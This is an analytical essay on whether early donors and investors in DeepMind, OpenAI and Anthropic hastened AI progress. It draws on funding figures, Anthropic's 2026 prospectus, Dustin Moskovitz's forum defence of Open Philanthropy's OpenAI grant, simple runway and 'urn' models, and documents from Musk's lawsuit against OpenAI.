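# Did the early funders of frontier AI labs speed up AI?

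## Early money at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

A frontier lab trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Three of the best known are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit and later made ChatGPT. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021.

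DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were first funded by a small number of donors and investors. Some of these funders contributed because they feared what advanced AI might do, and they wanted a say in how it was built or wanted cautious people among the builders. Critics say the money brought powerful AI closer. The best-known defence of the early funders is that the labs would have existed anyway with money from others, and that the early funding changed the timing at most. To judge that defence, we need to know how much money the early funders provided, when they provided it, and what other funding the labs could have found.

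### What the money pays for

A frontier lab spends mainly on researchers and on training compute, the calculation needed to train a model. Training means running large amounts of text or other data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output improves. This takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a lab has to buy or rent before it knows whether the model will be any good.

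The fullest public accounts of such spending are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of that, or 58 percent, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That figure includes the chips and power that run finished models for customers as well as training, but it gives the order of magnitude. Everything else, including salaries, came to a little over $5 billion.

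Anthropic's revenue came late. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and the company had operating losses of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic was five years old when it made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

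A new AI lab has to hire researchers and pay for chips before it earns anything, and it may have to train several models before one is good enough to sell. A bank would want to see income or assets before lending, and a new lab has neither, so the money has to come from donors who expect nothing back or from investors who take shares and wait. A lab's runway is how long it can keep going, calculated as its cash divided by its net monthly spending. A lab with $12 million that spends $1 million a month more than it earns has a runway of one year.

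### Who paid, and on what terms

DeepMind raised venture capital by selling shares to professional investors in successive rounds, called series A, B, C and so on. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, was an early investor. Accounts of how DeepMind started often mention Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, alongside Thiel, but Tallinn says this is misleading. His investment fund skipped the series A round, invested in series B and C, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. DeepMind never sold shares to the public, so it never had to publish a prospectus like the one Anthropic filed.

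OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by gifts, and its most prominent donor was Elon Musk. At the launch in 2015, there was talk of as much as $1 billion in eventual donations. In 2023 Musk wrote that he had given $100 million. He later testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI*. The $38 million is the best figure because Musk gave it under questioning in court, where he had every reason to want a larger one. He made quarterly donations and also paid the rent on an office building.

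The other large gift came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, more than fourteen times what Musk and Open Philanthropy had given combined.

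Anthropic sold shares from the start. Moskovitz took part in its $124 million round in 2021, according to Forbes India. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares in a round that Anthropic announced in 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried all had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers.

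| Lab | Funder | When | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Founders Fund | Early venture funding, before Google bought the company in 2014 | – | Shares |
| DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn's investment fund | Series B and C, before 2014 | Ended with a stake of about 1% | Shares |
| OpenAI | Elon Musk | OpenAI's early years, from 2015 | $38 million, by his testimony | Gifts to a nonprofit; Musk sat on the board until 2018 |
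| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | From March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Gift for general support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 2019 | $1 billion | Investment in the profit-making arm |
| Anthropic | Dustin Moskovitz and others | 2021 | $124 million for the whole round | Shares; Moskovitz served as a board observer, without a vote |
| Anthropic | FTX | 2022 | $500 million | Shares without votes |

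The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Open Philanthropy published the amount and terms of its funding at the time. Anthropic's prospectus is of limited help in identifying the company's early backers, because the only significant shareholders it discloses are Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. It does not name investors who hold less than 5 percent and are not selling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which lists Tallinn as a backer based on other reports.

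According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised a total of $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026. The 2021 round and the FTX purchase together make up less than half of 1 percent of that. But Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, so it had used only about $9.4 billion in five years, net of what it earned. The two early sums equal about 7 percent of that smaller figure. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and at that rate the 2021 round would have lasted two and a half days.

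These ratios don't measure the effect of the early money, which depends on what would have happened without it. A large gift may change nothing if other donors were ready to give, whereas a small one can decide the future of a lab that is about to miss its payroll.

### The meaning of "counterfactual"

Philosophers and economists call that missing course of events the counterfactual. Suppose a neighbour drives Anna to the station and she catches the 8.15 train. If a bus would have got her there in time for the same train, the lift saved her the fare. If the bus would have put her on the 8.45, the lift saved her half an hour. If there was no bus and she had a job interview that morning, the lift may have decided whether she got the job. The effect of the lift depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

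An early funder is like the neighbour. The bus stands for replacement, meaning that other funders supply some or all of the missing money, sooner or later. The half-hour is a lab timing effect, a change in when a given lab reaches a given result. The lost job is an existence effect, a change in the chance that the lab exists or survives.

The fears about early funding concern more than one lab, however. Without early funding, a lab may reach a result a year later, but a rival may still reach it when the first lab would have. The field timing effect is the change in the date at which anyone first reaches a result. People who worry about when powerful AI will arrive care most about this effect, which can be close to zero even when the effect on a single lab is large.

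The answer also depends on which funders one imagines removing. Moskovitz and Tuna put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tallinn put money into both DeepMind and Anthropic. People at the labs also knew the funders. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. If a single funder in this circle had held back, the others might have made up the difference. If everyone who paid out of concern about AI had held back, only ordinary investors or large technology companies could have filled the gap. A defender of the funders could therefore be right about a single funder but wrong about the whole group, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from people who have different cases in mind.

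### Why people disagree about speed

Even if the early money brought some important result forward by a year, people would disagree about whether to thank the funders or blame them.

People who fear advanced AI count the year as a loss because they think AI that arrives sooner leaves less time for safety research, regulation and agreements between states. Tuna expressed a milder form of this worry in late 2025, when she told Forbes India that society and institutions might find it hard to keep up with the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from his research post at Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

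People who expect large benefits from AI count getting it a year sooner as a gain. Anthropic's prospectus, as Business Standard summarised it, rests on a bet that AI will transform the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation or electricity did. If something like that is true, and the results are good, a year's delay means a year in which people go without medicines and income they could have had. On this view, the funders don't need to argue that their early money changed little, because speeding up AI would be to their credit.

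Most of the people involved hold some of both views. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it broadly expected continuing progress in AI research to be good for society, and it funded OpenAI as part of its work on catastrophic risk. Tuna has compared AI with nuclear power. In her account, early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry nearly out of existence, which stalled it for decades and set back progress on climate change. By that reasoning, moving too fast with AI can forfeit its benefits as well as cause harm, so even someone who cares only about the benefits might prefer a slower start.

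In its published case for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy wrote strikingly little about whether the money would speed up AI. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, and counted that in OpenAI's favour because it wanted to be close to an organisation that might matter a great deal if transformative AI came within twenty years. It treated the arrival date as something to prepare for, and did not estimate whether $30 million might change that date. Open Philanthropy also said it could not convey its full thinking about the size of the grant, so its staff may well have considered the question in private.

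### Where the dispute stood in November 2026

People who work on AI safety had argued about these payments for years, and Anthropic's initial public offering brought the argument to a much wider audience. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus and planned to list on Nasdaq, and trading began on 19 November. The company's market value at the end of the first day was $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

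Amodei told CNBC that day that the push and pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared the new pace of AI to a car that could suddenly go 200 miles an hour, and said Anthropic would choose to drive at 90 for now. Anthropic's prospectus is less reassuring, at least as thezvi reads it, because the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

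"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said in a statement to The New York Times (article reposted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He added that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other company at the frontier should slow down. Anthropic was the second lab he had helped to start that disappointed him. He had earlier fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

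He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, well before the listing. Tuna told Forbes India that they did this to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The concern about a conflict has some basis, because the couple also fund research and policy advocacy that aim to influence what Anthropic and OpenAI do. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025 and, by the New York Times account, billions a year later. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to say which nonprofit holds it, so outsiders cannot yet trace how the money is eventually used.

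The transfer affects whether Moskovitz and Tuna profit from Anthropic's growth, and the statement about safety and racing concerns their reasons. Neither shows whether their money hastened that growth. The $124 million funded whatever the young company did, so money meant for safety could also speed up AI development.

Tuna also said that she and Moskovitz backed the two labs "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". She was contrasting their motives with those of the investors who crowded in later, which is fair. But her remark also makes the usual defence, that other investors would have replaced their money, look less certain. If nobody could see that the labs would make money, investors who wanted a return had little reason to step in. Venture firms did pass on Anthropic for years, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, partly because they thought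 it cared too much about safety and too little about selling things. Moskovitz has defended the OpenAI gift by arguing that it gave the lab more runway, which affected its timeline but not whether it existed.

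## The argument that early money changed OpenAI's dates and not its existence

Moskovitz made that case on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some years after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, a forum user asked whether anyone knew how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz answered that Karnofsky had urged the rest of the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, and that a board member's counterfactual influence is hard to establish. He suspected the user was worried that Open Philanthropy had helped create an organisation that might otherwise never have existed, which he thought was a misunderstanding. Two other users pressed him on this. One asked about the terms OpenAI could have got elsewhere, and the other about the chance that its experiments would fail.

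Some copies of the thread show Moskovitz's comments as anonymous, but they appear word for word under his name on his user page, where he also writes about decisions he makes with Tuna and about Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana. Moskovitz could look up what people had written in 2016, when the grant was under discussion, and he says he did so and talked it over with Karnofsky before replying. But he was defending how his own money was spent, he relied on a colleague who had sat on the board, and he quoted none of the messages.

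### What Moskovitz claimed

He never set his argument out as a list, but it comes to four claims:

1. OpenAI would have started without the grant. Moskovitz gave "effectively 0%" probability to its not starting up.
2. With less cash, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm earlier than it did. Alternatively, the donors from its first round would have given more.
3. OpenAI would have got this other money on roughly equally good terms.
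4. The grant therefore did not speed up AI. Moskovitz was "quite skeptical" that it had, and hoped that it had even slowed things down.

His first comment didn't claim that OpenAI could have found equally good terms elsewhere, but he agreed that this was his position when a critic asked. His argument depends on this claim, because finding another funder leaves a lab's work unchanged only if that funder offers about as much money and asks for about as little in return. An investor who put in the same amount but wanted a product within a year would have changed OpenAI's research programme.

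His hope that the grant slowed AI down is hard to reconcile with that claim. If other funders would have replaced Open Philanthropy's money in full and on equal terms, the grant changed nothing. To have slowed OpenAI, it must have kept out funders who would have pushed the lab harder, such as investors in a hurry for growth. Moskovitz may have thought each of these possible without settling on one, which would be reasonable in a forum comment. But evidence that other funders would have fully replaced the grant is also evidence that it didn't slow OpenAI down.

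OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant, since the lab was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the money. The critic who had asked about terms accepted this and said that most people who worry about the grant imagine an OpenAI that still existed but had less money, took a worse deal from investors, or had to do something it liked less than giving Open Philanthropy a board seat. Any of these might have slowed OpenAI down, and the critic assumed that AI progress as a whole would then have slowed too.

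### Existence, the lab's dates and the field's dates

An existence effect includes survival as well as birth, and Moskovitz's "effectively 0%" is only about birth. The other critic asked whether OpenAI, without the $30 million, would have become successful enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its cash ran out. A lab can fail to attract that kind of investment without closing. It might carry on for years with a few dozen researchers, publish some respectable papers, and never train a model at the frontier. In that case OpenAI would still have existed, but it would have been a very different lab to anyone worried about the pace of AI.

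Moskovitz's claim that OpenAI would have raised money sooner is about the date of a fundraising round, whereas the lab timing effect that worries the critics is about the date of a research result. An earlier round could lead to a later result, because a lab that has to raise money in a hurry may get a smaller sum.

Moskovitz concluded that the grant did not speed up AI, but its effect on the field depends on how far behind OpenAI's rivals were as well as on OpenAI's own dates. Suppose OpenAI would reach some result in January with the grant and in October without it, and another lab is on course for April. The grant then moves OpenAI's date forward by nine months and the field's date by three. If the other lab is on course for February, the field's date moves by one month. Neither Moskovitz nor his critics discussed rivals in the thread. Moskovitz argued that the grant had almost no effect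 on OpenAI, which would mean it had almost no effect on the field either. His critics argued that it did have an effect on OpenAI, and assumed that a slower OpenAI would have meant slower AI.

A user in another forum discussion argued that the grant could be a net harm even if it contributed only 0.001 percent to speeding up the race. As a share of ten years of progress, that is a little under an hour. Whether an hour could outweigh the good a grant does depends on what one thinks is at stake. But the argument assumes that the grant sped up progress rather than slowed it, and with OpenAI the direction of the effect is as uncertain as its size.

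### How long $30 million lasts

Moskovitz's second claim depends on runway, which is a lab's cash divided by its net monthly spending. A lab that has $60 million and spends $2.5 million a month more than it earns has a runway of 24 months. A gift of $30 million extends that to 36 months. The gift would add twelve months however much cash the lab already had, because the added runway is the gift divided by net monthly spending.

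Labs start looking for more money before they run out. If this one starts when it has six months of cash left, it starts in month 18 without the gift and in month 30 with it, so the gift still delays the search by twelve months. If other donors would have replaced part of the gift, the delay shrinks in proportion. If they would have replaced two thirds of it, the lab would be $10 million short without the gift and would have to start looking four months earlier than with it.

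All of this assumes that the lab keeps its monthly spending the same and saves the gift for later. It could instead spend the whole $90 million over the original 24 months, or $45 million a year, 50% more than before. It would then start looking for money on the same date as it would have without the gift, but would have hired more people and run more experiments by then. Moskovitz pictured the gift as giving the lab more time, while his critics feared it would make the lab move faster. We can't tell from the runway formula which a lab will choose, and an ambitious young lab will probably do some of each.

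OpenAI's tax filings give some idea of how long the $30 million grant could have funded it. OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016 and just under $30 million in 2017, so the grant would have covered nearly three years at the 2016 rate and about one at the 2017 rate. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, some people online used an estimate that OpenAI cost $9 million a year to run and concluded that the money would last three years, which would have been about right for the year before. The nonprofit's filings stop being a good guide to the lab's costs in 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its staff and research into the for-profit arm.

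Open Philanthropy also paid in yearly instalments of $10 million, so the grant could not have rescued a lab that was short by $30 million in 2017. One instalment covered about a third of that year's spending, a substantial share for a single donor, but OpenAI probably did not need it to survive if the other two thirds were secure. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any one organisation's budget, but that OpenAI had significant revenue from elsewhere and it was comfortable with the proportion. It published no figures for the other revenue.

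OpenAI's spending nearly tripled in a year, which fits the critics' account better than Moskovitz's, since a lab that treats new money as a reserve doesn't grow that fast. The filings show that OpenAI spent $7.9 million in 2017 on cloud computing, or computers rented from other companies. Open Philanthropy's instalment for that year would have covered that bill with $2 million left over. But OpenAI may have planned to grow that fast anyway and paid for it with Musk's donations, so the fact that spending rose with income doesn't show which donor's money made the difference.

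### Less cash could have meant faster or slower

If Open Philanthropy had declined to give and nobody else had stepped in for a while, OpenAI would have run short of money about a year sooner, at its 2017 rate of spending. Two very different outcomes could have followed.

Moskovitz hoped that Open Philanthropy's grant had slowed things down. He seems to have thought that, without it, a shortage of money would have forced OpenAI's leaders to create the for-profit arm in 2018 instead of 2019. A large investor would then have arrived and large-scale chip buying would have begun a year earlier, and OpenAI's big models would have followed sooner. If so, the grant held AI back by letting OpenAI remain a pure nonprofit for longer.

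Critics argue that without Open Philanthropy's gift, OpenAI would have cut back before raising money from investors. It would have run fewer experiments, lost a few researchers to better-paid jobs, and had less to show investors, who would have offered a smaller sum or asked for another year of results first. The big models would have come later, so on this account the gift sped up AI.

Whether less early money would have hastened or delayed OpenAI's for-profit arm depends on what was holding it up. Less money would have hastened it if OpenAI's leaders were putting off an unwelcome change for as long as their cash allowed, but delayed it if they were ready to change and had too little to show investors. OpenAI later said that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They therefore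 had a reason to go commercial while Open Philanthropy's first instalment was still new, which makes it less likely that they finally did so because they were running out of money. However, about two years passed before Microsoft invested, and having someone else cover a third of the costs would have made it easier to take that long.

The two stories can also both be partly true. When the critic who worried about failed experiments suggested that OpenAI might never have reached the level it needed, Moskovitz asked why the outcome had to be all or nothing, and whether OpenAI couldn't have raised less money at a lower valuation. A valuation is the price that investors put on the whole company. A company that sells a tenth of itself receives $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, but only $30 million at a valuation of $300 million.

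This argument answers the fear that OpenAI would have collapsed, but it gives little support to the claim that the grant did not speed OpenAI up, because a lab that raises less can buy less computing. To use invented figures, if OpenAI had raised $300 million in mid-2018 instead of $1 billion in mid-2019, it would have been ahead for the first year because it could have trained models that the real OpenAI could not yet afford. But if it then spent $150 million a year, it would have needed new investors by mid-2020, when the OpenAI with $1 billion would still have had plenty of money. Whether the grant sped up or slowed down a particular model would then depend on whether that model came out in 2019 or 2021.

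### The urn

Moskovitz's critic thought a modest sum could matter because frontier research is messy. In 2017, nobody at OpenAI could have said which experiments would work. When an expensive experiment disappoints, researchers can drop the approach, or they can change a few of the settings they chose before training and try again. Their choice may depend on how much money they have left, and the second attempt may be the one that impresses investors.

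To make this precise, the critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. The critic chose these numbers only to illustrate the idea. The chance that a single draw fails is 0.99, so the chance that *n* draws all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one win is

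1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With $60 million a lab can make 60 draws, and its chance of a breakthrough is 45 percent. With $90 million it can make 90 draws, and the chance rises to 60 percent. An extra $30 million adds less to that chance as the lab gets richer, because the extra draws matter only if all the others fail.

| Money without the grant | Chance of a breakthrough | Chance with $30 million more | Gain in percentage points |
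|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 26.0% | 45.3% | 19.3 |
| $60 million | 45.3% | 59.5% | 14.2 |
| $200 million | 86.6% | 90.1% | 3.5 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The critic accepted the result at the bottom of the table, writing that the increase must be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million without a very impressive model. So even on the urn model, the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI could have drawn on. Moskovitz said that OpenAI had "up to $1B" in grants from its original funders, which it should have been able to draw on if needed. If that money was available, the grant made almost no difference on the critic's own model. If the donors would have stopped at something like the $38 million that Musk says he gave, OpenAI was near the top of the table, where an extra $30 million makes a large difference.

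The urn also gives a rough estimate of dates. At 1 percent a draw, a lab needs 100 draws on average before it wins, so one that makes 30 draws a year waits about 40 months. If a funder adds $10 million a year for three years, as Open Philanthropy did, and the lab spends all of it on extra draws, the average wait falls to about 33 months. A gain of seven months is large for a grant of this size, but the calculation assumes that every extra dollar goes into experiments, that nobody else would have replaced any of the money, and that the lab can keep paying for its original 30 draws a year until it wins. If its regular funding might run out, the grant could matter more.

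Real experiments differ from draws in ways that could change the answer in either direction. Researchers learn from failures, so the fortieth attempt should have better odds than the first, and a lab that stops early loses its best draws. But a lab with less money would drop its least promising experiments first, which would reduce its chance of success less than losing average draws. OpenAI also spent much of its budget on salaries, and it is hard to convert another year of a good researcher's work into a number of draws.

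### A lower bar for the next round

Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy, mainly because the critic assumed that OpenAI needed its next model to bring in $1 billion. He argued that if the $30 million mattered, then without it OpenAI would have needed only to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, when its cash ran low. Companies call this a bridging round, a smaller investment that keeps them going until they have the results to raise a larger one. A company can raise $30 million with a far less impressive model than it would need to raise $1 billion.

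His reply can be added to the urn model. Suppose the urn also holds silver balls, each standing for a result good enough to raise $30 million, and one draw in ten produces one. With 60 draws, the chance of at least one silver ball is 99.8 percent, so another 30 draws can add less than a fifth of a percentage point. The lab then almost always gets its bridging round and keeps drawing until it finds the winning ball. Moskovitz and his critic could agree about how unpredictable research is and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks investors will fund a lab that has drawn a silver ball and the other thinks they will wait for the winning ball.

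As evidence that investors pay for silver, Moskovitz pointed to Vicarious, an AI company on whose board he had sat. He described it as a pure research lab for most of its life. He wrote that it raised round after round of funding, each time by finding someone who got excited about the story and by meeting smaller performance milestones. When Vicarious later tried robotics and earned a little revenue, investors valued it less, because they had been paying for what the lab might become.

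He also said he had seen many machine-learning companies raise money as straightforwardly as other technology start-ups, especially when the founders had strong professional backgrounds, as OpenAI's did. The critic replied that most such companies build products on methods that already work, whereas OpenAI was trying to advance the methods themselves. Vicarious is a better counterexample to that objection than the other companies on his list. In its 2017 account of the grant, Open Philanthropy named Vicarious as a possible third leading lab beside OpenAI and DeepMind, though it said Vicarious published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

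Still, Vicarious is one company, and Moskovitz could cite it because it lasted long enough to raise many rounds. Research labs that ran out of money after a disappointing first year would have been harder to remember. He also passed over a legal difference. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so it had no valuation and no shares to sell. To raise a bridging round from investors, it would first have had to set up its for-profit arm, which it did only in 2019. His claim that the money could easily have been replaced therefore depended on his other claim, that OpenAI would have gone commercial earlier. If it had still waited until 2019, only donors could have filled the gap.

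The critic doubted that even a for-profit OpenAI would have found it easy to raise money. If it had done nothing remarkable as a nonprofit, it would have been one of many AI start-ups asking the same investors for funding. This is a fair point about a $1 billion round but a weaker one about a $30 million round, because promising start-ups do raise that much and OpenAI had some of the best-known researchers in the field.

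### What a board seat costs

The critic who had asked about terms argued instead from the deal itself. A director votes on the budget and on who runs the organisation, so a board seat looks like a major concession. We can't see the offers OpenAI turned down or never received, but if it agreed to give up a seat, the alternatives were probably worse. Economists call this reasoning from revealed preference.

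Moskovitz disputed that the board seat was a major concession. Outside hostile situations, such as an activist investor buying into a public company to force changes on it, he didn't think companies gave up much by granting one. Young companies routinely give seats to their largest backers, and want good relations with their backers and their board anyway. He described Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its chief executive, as inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with "no worries if not." In his account, Altman was not seeking a grant to escape a bad deal elsewhere and offering a seat to secure it.

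A relaxed invitation is decent evidence that OpenAI was not desperate, but weaker evidence that it could have raised equally good money elsewhere. Professional fundraisers learn to sound relaxed, and a lab with two years of cash can feel relaxed about a gift that will still change what it does in the third year.

According to the account that Open Philanthropy published in 2017, OpenAI made the first approach, about possible funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the grant it eventually made, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Neither side mentioned this in the thread. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account before publication and presumably did not object to it. Moskovitz may have been remembering a later stage of the talks.

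If Open Philanthropy proposed the arrangement, then OpenAI was not offering foundations a board seat in exchange for money, and the revealed-preference argument is somewhat weaker. But the same account makes it plausible that Open Philanthropy could have simply agreed to the original request. OpenAI would then have received money for safety research, perhaps much less than $30 million, and Karnofsky might not have joined the board. Instead, Open Philanthropy widened a request for safety money into general support for a lab that, by Open Philanthropy's own description, was working mostly on advancing the state of the art. A safety grant would have freed some of OpenAI's other money for other work, so the difference in what OpenAI could spend on its main research is smaller than the difference between the two grants, though it is unlikely to be zero.

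The revealed-preference argument is also weaker if OpenAI wanted Karnofsky on its board, as it may have, for his advice or for the good opinion of people who worried about AI. The seat would then have been part of what OpenAI gained from the deal, and we couldn't infer from its willingness to provide one whether it was short of money.

### What would settle the disagreement

Moskovitz would have a strong case if he could point to a donor who was ready in 2017 to add about $10 million a year with no more conditions than Open Philanthropy attached. Otherwise, he would need evidence that OpenAI could have set up its for-profit arm about a year earlier and found investors who would not interfere with its research. His hope that the grant slowed AI down needs more specific evidence, such as board minutes or messages from 2018 in which OpenAI's leaders tied the timing of the for-profit arm to how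 much cash they had left. A message saying they could delay it until the spring would support him better than stories about other start-ups.

His critics would have to show that OpenAI was short enough of money for $10 million a year to change what it did. The best evidence would be a cash forecast from early 2017 with and without the grant, and a list of the hires or experiments OpenAI would have forgone without it. They would then have to connect one of those experiments to OpenAI's later funding, for instance by showing that it influenced Microsoft's decision to invest. If, without the grant, OpenAI would have had a smaller reserve in 2018 but the same results in 2019, the critics would have little case that the grant sped it up.

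Some of this correspondence has become public through Musk's dispute with OpenAI, and it is mainly relevant to how willing OpenAI's other donors were to keep donating.

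## Whether others would have paid for OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Over three weeks the jury heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and saw emails and diary entries from OpenAI's first years. These documents are the best evidence available on whether someone else would have replaced a given donor's money, though the lawyers weren't trying to establish that, because they record whom OpenAI asked for money, who refused, and what the others wanted in return.

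Each witness had an interest in his answer. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, and his claim looked stronger the more OpenAI owed to him. Altman had to justify the for-profit arm, so it suited him if gifts could never have paid for OpenAI's work. Nadella was defending a stake that NDTV put at $135 billion, and it helped Microsoft to look like an investor that had taken a big risk. The men's writings from the time are better evidence than their testimony, though each side chose which documents to publish. GeekWire, whose reporters read more than 200 of the documents, called one large batch of exhibits a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI published its own selection on its blog.

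### The billion dollars announced in 2015

In the released emails compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested the lab to Musk in May 2015, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed a governing group of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz. Altman therefore had other rich backers in mind before OpenAI had a name, though the emails don't show whether he had asked any of them for money.

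Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to start with $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and in November 2015 he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment instead. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he added. OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). The total, about $135 million, was roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

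Moskovitz relied on this billion when he argued that OpenAI could have turned to its original funders. But Musk had picked the number to impress people, and only his promise to cover whatever the other donors didn't give backed it. If he broke that promise, OpenAI would have to find out how much the others were willing to give.

The promise did affect how OpenAI spent money. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and he asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000. A lab with $100 million and no guarantor might have spent more carefully.

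Other donors were slow to pay. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published by OpenAI, includes Brockman's notes on a conversation with Musk about fundraising in November 2017. Musk complained that he had tried hard to win over Gates, who hadn't even stopped by the office. Some of the people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. Musk had expected to be one donor among several, but had ended up providing 70 percent of the cash.

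Musk gave $38 million in total, so if his percentage was right, OpenAI had received at most about $54 million in cash donations by then, including at most about $16 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's first instalment of $10 million probably accounts for most of that $16 million, which leaves something like $6 million from all the remaining donors over two years. Musk was complaining, though, and may have exaggerated his share.

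### Computing at a discount

Large technology companies were more willing to help, though they offered computing rather than cash. Amazon had agreed to supply OpenAI with $50 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among the exhibits. Microsoft wanted to take Amazon's place. Hours after OpenAI announced its launch, Nadella had asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part.

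In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. The draft terms required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products, which Musk said made him feel nauseous. Within four days Microsoft had dropped that condition and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

At list prices, the discount was worth $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant. That figure overstates its value, because few large customers pay list prices and OpenAI would have bought less computing at those prices. OpenAI also couldn't use the discount to pay salaries. Still, two of the world's largest companies competed to provide it to a nonprofit that was less than a year old and had no shares to sell them. A defender of the early funders could reasonably cite this as evidence that others would have provided computing in place of the funders' money.

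### The break with Musk

By mid-2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play Dota 2, a team video game, and had concluded that they needed much more computing power. In July Ilya Sutskever, a founder and the lab's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the chips would cost no more than $12 million, and that running them over the next year would cost another $5 million to $6 million. Donors could have covered that, but he also expected the spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought that building AI as capable as a person might eventually take almost $10 billion of hardware.

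Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, but disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, to be chief executive, and to control the company at the start. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could leave one person in absolute control of a very powerful technology. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

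Altman testified that Musk had been giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This $20 million a year was twice Open Philanthropy's yearly instalment and about two thirds of what OpenAI spent in 2017. Altman told the jury that losing the money left OpenAI with an extremely short runway. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that he felt Musk had "abandoned" the lab and put it in "a very difficult place".

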